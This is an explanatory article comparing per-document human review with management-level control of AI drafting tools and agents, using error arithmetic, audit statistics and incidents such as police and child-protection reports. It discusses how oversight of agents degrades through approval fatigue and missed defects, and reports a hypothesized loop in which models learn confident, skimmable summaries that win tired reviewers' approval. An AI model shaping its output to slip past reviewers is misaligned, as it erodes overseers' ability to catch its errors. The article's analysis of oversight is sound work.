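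One group approved or refused each action and blocked 60% of the unwanted ones. Another group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked 40%. In a third group, where an AI model decided which actions to put to the person, the figure was 54%.

The rules did little because participants seldom used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Some of that gap may reflect differences in who was still making decisions, since participants who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw those actions.

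Yan's participants were not managers. They had no test results to guide their rules, no error figures to monitor and only about 11 minutes for the whole exercise. Late in recruitment, Yan also added people only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Still, a company's managers could easily make the same mistake and use their authority to recreate human-in-the-loop oversight, by writing an AI policy that requires "human review" for every type of document and rules nothing out.

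A second experiment is less directly relevant because it compared human-in-the-loop with full automation, and nobody in it had authority over whether to use the model. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes how 292 students in Zurich predicted other people's maths scores with optional help from a statistical model. Adding a human monitor to the automated decision made students more willing to use the model but made the decisions less accurate.

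### The error formula

Without a direct test, a formula can at least show where each model could make a difference:

Errors released = N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of AI outputs, e is the share that contain a material error, and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. For simplicity, we assume that each faulty output contains one error and that reviewers add none.

Assume, for illustration, that an organisation produces 1,000 drafts, that 5% contain a material error, and that reviewers catch a third of the faulty drafts, as the physicians did in the patient portal study. About 33 of the 50 faulty drafts would then get through.

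Reviewing each draft changes only d, the catch rate. To cut the 33 errors to 20, reviewers would have to raise it from 33% to 60%. People in command can also reduce e, for instance by replacing the tool or restricting its sources, and N, by using the tool for fewer documents.

Reducing N works best when the errors are concentrated. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 drafts are complex safety summaries and contain 30 of the 50 errors. Managers give those 200 to human writers. The AI's other 800 drafts contain 20 errors, of which about 13 get through. If 5% of the human writers' drafts contain a material error, that adds ten errors, of which about seven get through. In total, about 20 errors get through, the same as with the much better reviewers.

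| Change | Further assumption | Errors released |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33 |
| Better review of each draft | Catch rate rises to 60% | 20 |
| Better AI tool | Error rate falls to 2.5%, catch rate stays the same | 17 |
| Better AI tool, less careful reviewers | Error rate falls to 2.5%, catch rate falls to 20% | 20 |
| People write the 200 complex drafts | 5% of those drafts contain an error | 20 |
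| People write the 200 complex drafts | 15% of those drafts contain an error | 33 |
| Managers replace review with an audit of 60 drafts | Auditors also catch a third of errors | 49 |

In the table, the effect of authority over the tool on errors varies. Taking work away from the AI reduces errors only if people make fewer errors in that work, so managers also need an error rate for human writing. The last row has the worst result because an organisation that stops reviewing each draft releases almost every error in the current batch. It can benefit only if the audit leads it to improve or withdraw the tool before the next batch.

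### What an audit can find

An audit here means rechecking randomly chosen drafts to find out how well the tool is working. If 5% of drafts contain errors, the chance that a sample of 60 has no errors is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who never misses an error therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If the auditor catches only a third of errors, each draft has a 1.67% chance of producing a finding (5% × ⅓), and the chance of finding at least one error in 60 drafts falls to about 64% (1 − 0.9833⁶⁰). The auditor would have to read about 180 drafts to bring that chance back to 95%.

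A weak auditor can also make the tool look safe. The 60 drafts contain three errors on average, and this auditor finds one. Managers who divide one by 60 get an error rate of 1.7%. If they have set a limit of 2%, they will keep a tool whose real error rate is 5%.

Human-in-command oversight still requires capable reviewers, but it gives them more time for each document because they check only a sample. Reviewing 1,000 drafts for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, while auditing a sample of 60 for an hour each takes 60 hours. An auditor with an hour and the source tables should catch more errors in a draft than a hurried reviewer, and managers can measure the difference by planting known errors in the sample.

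Random audits are poor at finding rare errors, however good the auditor. If one draft in 200 omits a serious safety finding, an audit of 60 drafts has only a 26% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 600 drafts. At that point, the organisation might as well review every document where such an omission could occur.

### Organisations that restricted an AI tool

In December 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. A lawyer for the worker's department reviewed the report only after it had gone to the court, according to Simpson Grierson's *Workplace use of GenAI breaches privacy laws*. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), then investigated and published the results as *Investigation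 into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report* says the department also checked a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT to draft documents. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Staff had received no specific training or guidance on generative AI. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT, Copilot and several similar tools for two years, according to HRD's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*.

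The block brings N in the formula close to zero. The search through a year of cases also revealed a pattern that nobody had noticed from individual documents. But an outside regulator ordered the block, and only after one faulty report had reached a court. The published accounts don't compare errors before and after the block, so they can't show whether the department's reports improved.

West Midlands Police in England paused its use of Microsoft Copilot after a police report mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. The report had helped to justify banning Maccabi supporters from a later match in Birmingham. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) also records an apology and an official review.

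Hospitals have sometimes found the problem themselves. In *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* (Becker's Hospital Review), Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio describes restarting a service-desk chatbot after its opt-out function failed and users got poor service. The article also describes an executive at another hospital who kept some disappointing AI projects because the vendors were still improving them. Both are human-in-command decisions, but only the first restricted a tool. Neither hospital gave an error rate.

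It is hard to find published cases in which routine monitoring led an organisation to withdraw a drafting tool before it did harm. Such withdrawals may be more common than they seem, because a company has little reason to announce that it has switched off a faulty tool.

### Command on paper

Managers may have authority over an AI tool without knowing what it does, or even that their staff use it. The chief constable of West Midlands Police repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI, then admitted weeks later that a false claim had come from Copilot, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. The force could suspend Copilot only after its leaders had established that Copilot was the source.

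Monitoring also takes money and expertise that many organisations lack. A study described in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* found that hospitals were more likely to test predictive models locally if they had built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger group. Scientific American reports that Stanford needed eight to ten months and 115 hours of work to audit two models for fairness and reliability. One person could work 115 hours in about three weeks, so most of the delay must have had other causes, and a faulty tool could have stayed in use throughout.

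*ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that healthcare also has no central system for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. Without one, even a hospital that monitors its own tools carefully will find it hard to tell whether its results are unusual. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, has expanded its reporting network to collect reports of AI errors and near misses.

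Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes the best-known case for moving authority to a higher level. Green concluded from research on earlier algorithms that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies give flawed algorithms undeserved legitimacy. Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in which institutions govern the algorithm and don't depend on one official to correct it.

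A committee that approves every tool and never looks at the results gives bad tools false legitimacy, just as a careless reviewer's signature does. But outsiders can check a committee's work more easily than a reviewer's attention. An inspector can ask for the list of permitted tools, the error limit and its date, the latest audit, and the last time someone restricted a tool. A company that can't produce these isn't exercising human-in-command oversight in practice.

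### Harm to individuals

Aggregate monitoring detects individual harm late. Gaube and colleagues describe it as analysing data from days or weeks, which can prevent future harm but can't stop output as it goes out. If the organisation in the example produces its 1,000 drafts in a month and audits them at the end, every uncaught error will already have reached a reader.

Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that a London patient was invited to diabetes screening because an AI-generated summary falsely recorded diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summary also included an invented hospital address. The patient discovered the error on seeing the notes. One false record among thousands would barely change a monthly error rate, and a random audit would probably miss it.

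This is a good reason to keep reviewing individual documents where one error could seriously hurt someone, but it is a weaker argument against human-in-command, since managers can keep that review. A hospital can also make it easy for patients to report errors and have someone investigate each report immediately instead of waiting for the monthly figures.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish's work when they warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations.

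A medical officer is in this position if they have until the evening to sign a 300-page report drafted by an AI tool that another department chose. The local lawyer in the Kansas patent case was only partly in this position, because he had not chosen the AI but could have looked up some citations or refused to sign.

Human-in-command oversight could make the problem worse if managers choose the tool and set the deadlines while only the reviewer remains liable. It could also correct the problem by recording who made those choices. In Victoria, OVIC directed its order at the department, which had given staff no guidance.

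Some personal liability may be worth keeping because the prospect of a penalty gives people a reason to check carefully. It should match what the person could control. A signer can reasonably be held responsible for failing to open a source they had, but managers should be held responsible if the workload left no time to open it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes a related idea, "meaningful human control", which concerns how much influence and awareness a person needs before it makes sense to hold them responsible. For documents, that would mean giving the signer the sources, enough time, and the power to stop the document and further use of the tool until someone has investigated.

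### Agents and long tasks

An AI agent could assemble a whole study report by finding the tables, choosing the results, writing the text and checking its own citations. Suppose this takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 18%. Mistakes can also spread. If the agent picks the wrong patient group at step three, every later percentage may be wrong yet consistent with the others.

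*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026 by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that reviewing the final output can't reliably catch such errors. Watching the agent work is hard too, because it produces plans, tool calls and intermediate text faster than a person can read them. If the agent keeps asking for permission, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. The paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the attention and skill needed to supervise it.

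Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train the next version of a system. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, that version may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

An experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the argument. In it, 36 people supervised a coding agent that wrote short Python programs, some of which contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

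Skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. People who often used agents did no better than those who didn't. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a visible failure may keep reviewers alert only briefly.

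The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but if feedback explains the rest, managers could raise d by rechecking past work and telling reviewers what they missed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes remedies that combine both models. Organisations would limit what an agent may do without approval and let it finish a unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. Organisations would also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training. Reviewers would do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills, and nobody would oversee a task they benefit from approving. The paper acknowledges that tracking reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse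 the data to judge performance.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they must keep in mind. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can fix exhausting shifts or a reviewer's lack of the right expertise. Both replies are reasonable, but the paper tested none of its remedies, so its case against approving every step is stronger than its case for any particular replacement.

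*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits in advance, watch the agent work or review the result afterwards, depending on factors such as risk and time pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. These users seem to be moving from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight on their own, but managers of regulated work would want to make that decision deliberately.

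### Full review for some documents, audits for the rest

Proposals for agents increasingly combine the models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging low-risk steps and checking them later, with a preview or explicit approval for high-impact steps such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly distinguishes steps that only read information from those that change something. An agent working on the safety summary could search the trial tables freely but would need approval before changing a death count or sending the report to a regulator.

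Less review might be safer if reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable at first and then tires. Of 125 possible agent actions, 83 needed approval or blocking. With a reviewer who could handle 25 requests before tiring, 57% of the risky actions got through when the system referred everything, and 42% when it referred only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that the effect could happen but not how large it is.

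Suppose that, in the earlier example, the 200 complex drafts contain 30 errors and the other 800 contain 20. Instead of reading all 1,000, reviewers read the 200 complex drafts and a random 60 of the rest. In the same total time, they can spend almost four times as long on each draft. Suppose the extra time raises their catch rate from 33% to 70%.

| Errors released | Review of all 1,000 drafts | Review of 200 complex drafts, audit of 60 others |
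|---|---|---|
| In complex drafts | 20 | 9 |
| In other drafts | 13 | 19 |
| Total | 33 | 28 |

The combination lets through fewer errors overall and less than half as many in the complex drafts, but more in the routine ones. The total is lower only if the extra time raises the catch rate above about 53%, so an organisation would have to measure that effect with its own reviewers before it stopped reading the routine drafts.

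The result also depends on sorting the documents correctly. Three AI-simulated reviewers in Turan's study agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, and people may find it just as hard to judge the risk of documents. In the patient portal study, a message about a child's stomach symptoms concealed a diabetic emergency, and a hospital that sorted messages by topic might have classed it as routine.

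Two tools with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company choosing between drafting tools could therefore test how much review each one needs to meet the company's error limit, as well as its accuracy.

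Court filings and most brokers' retail communications need individual review or approval, however well the AI tool has performed. Managers can add audits and restrict the tool, but someone still has to read each of these documents. Audits can replace individual review only where the rules allow it, such as for internal summaries or some brokers' correspondence.
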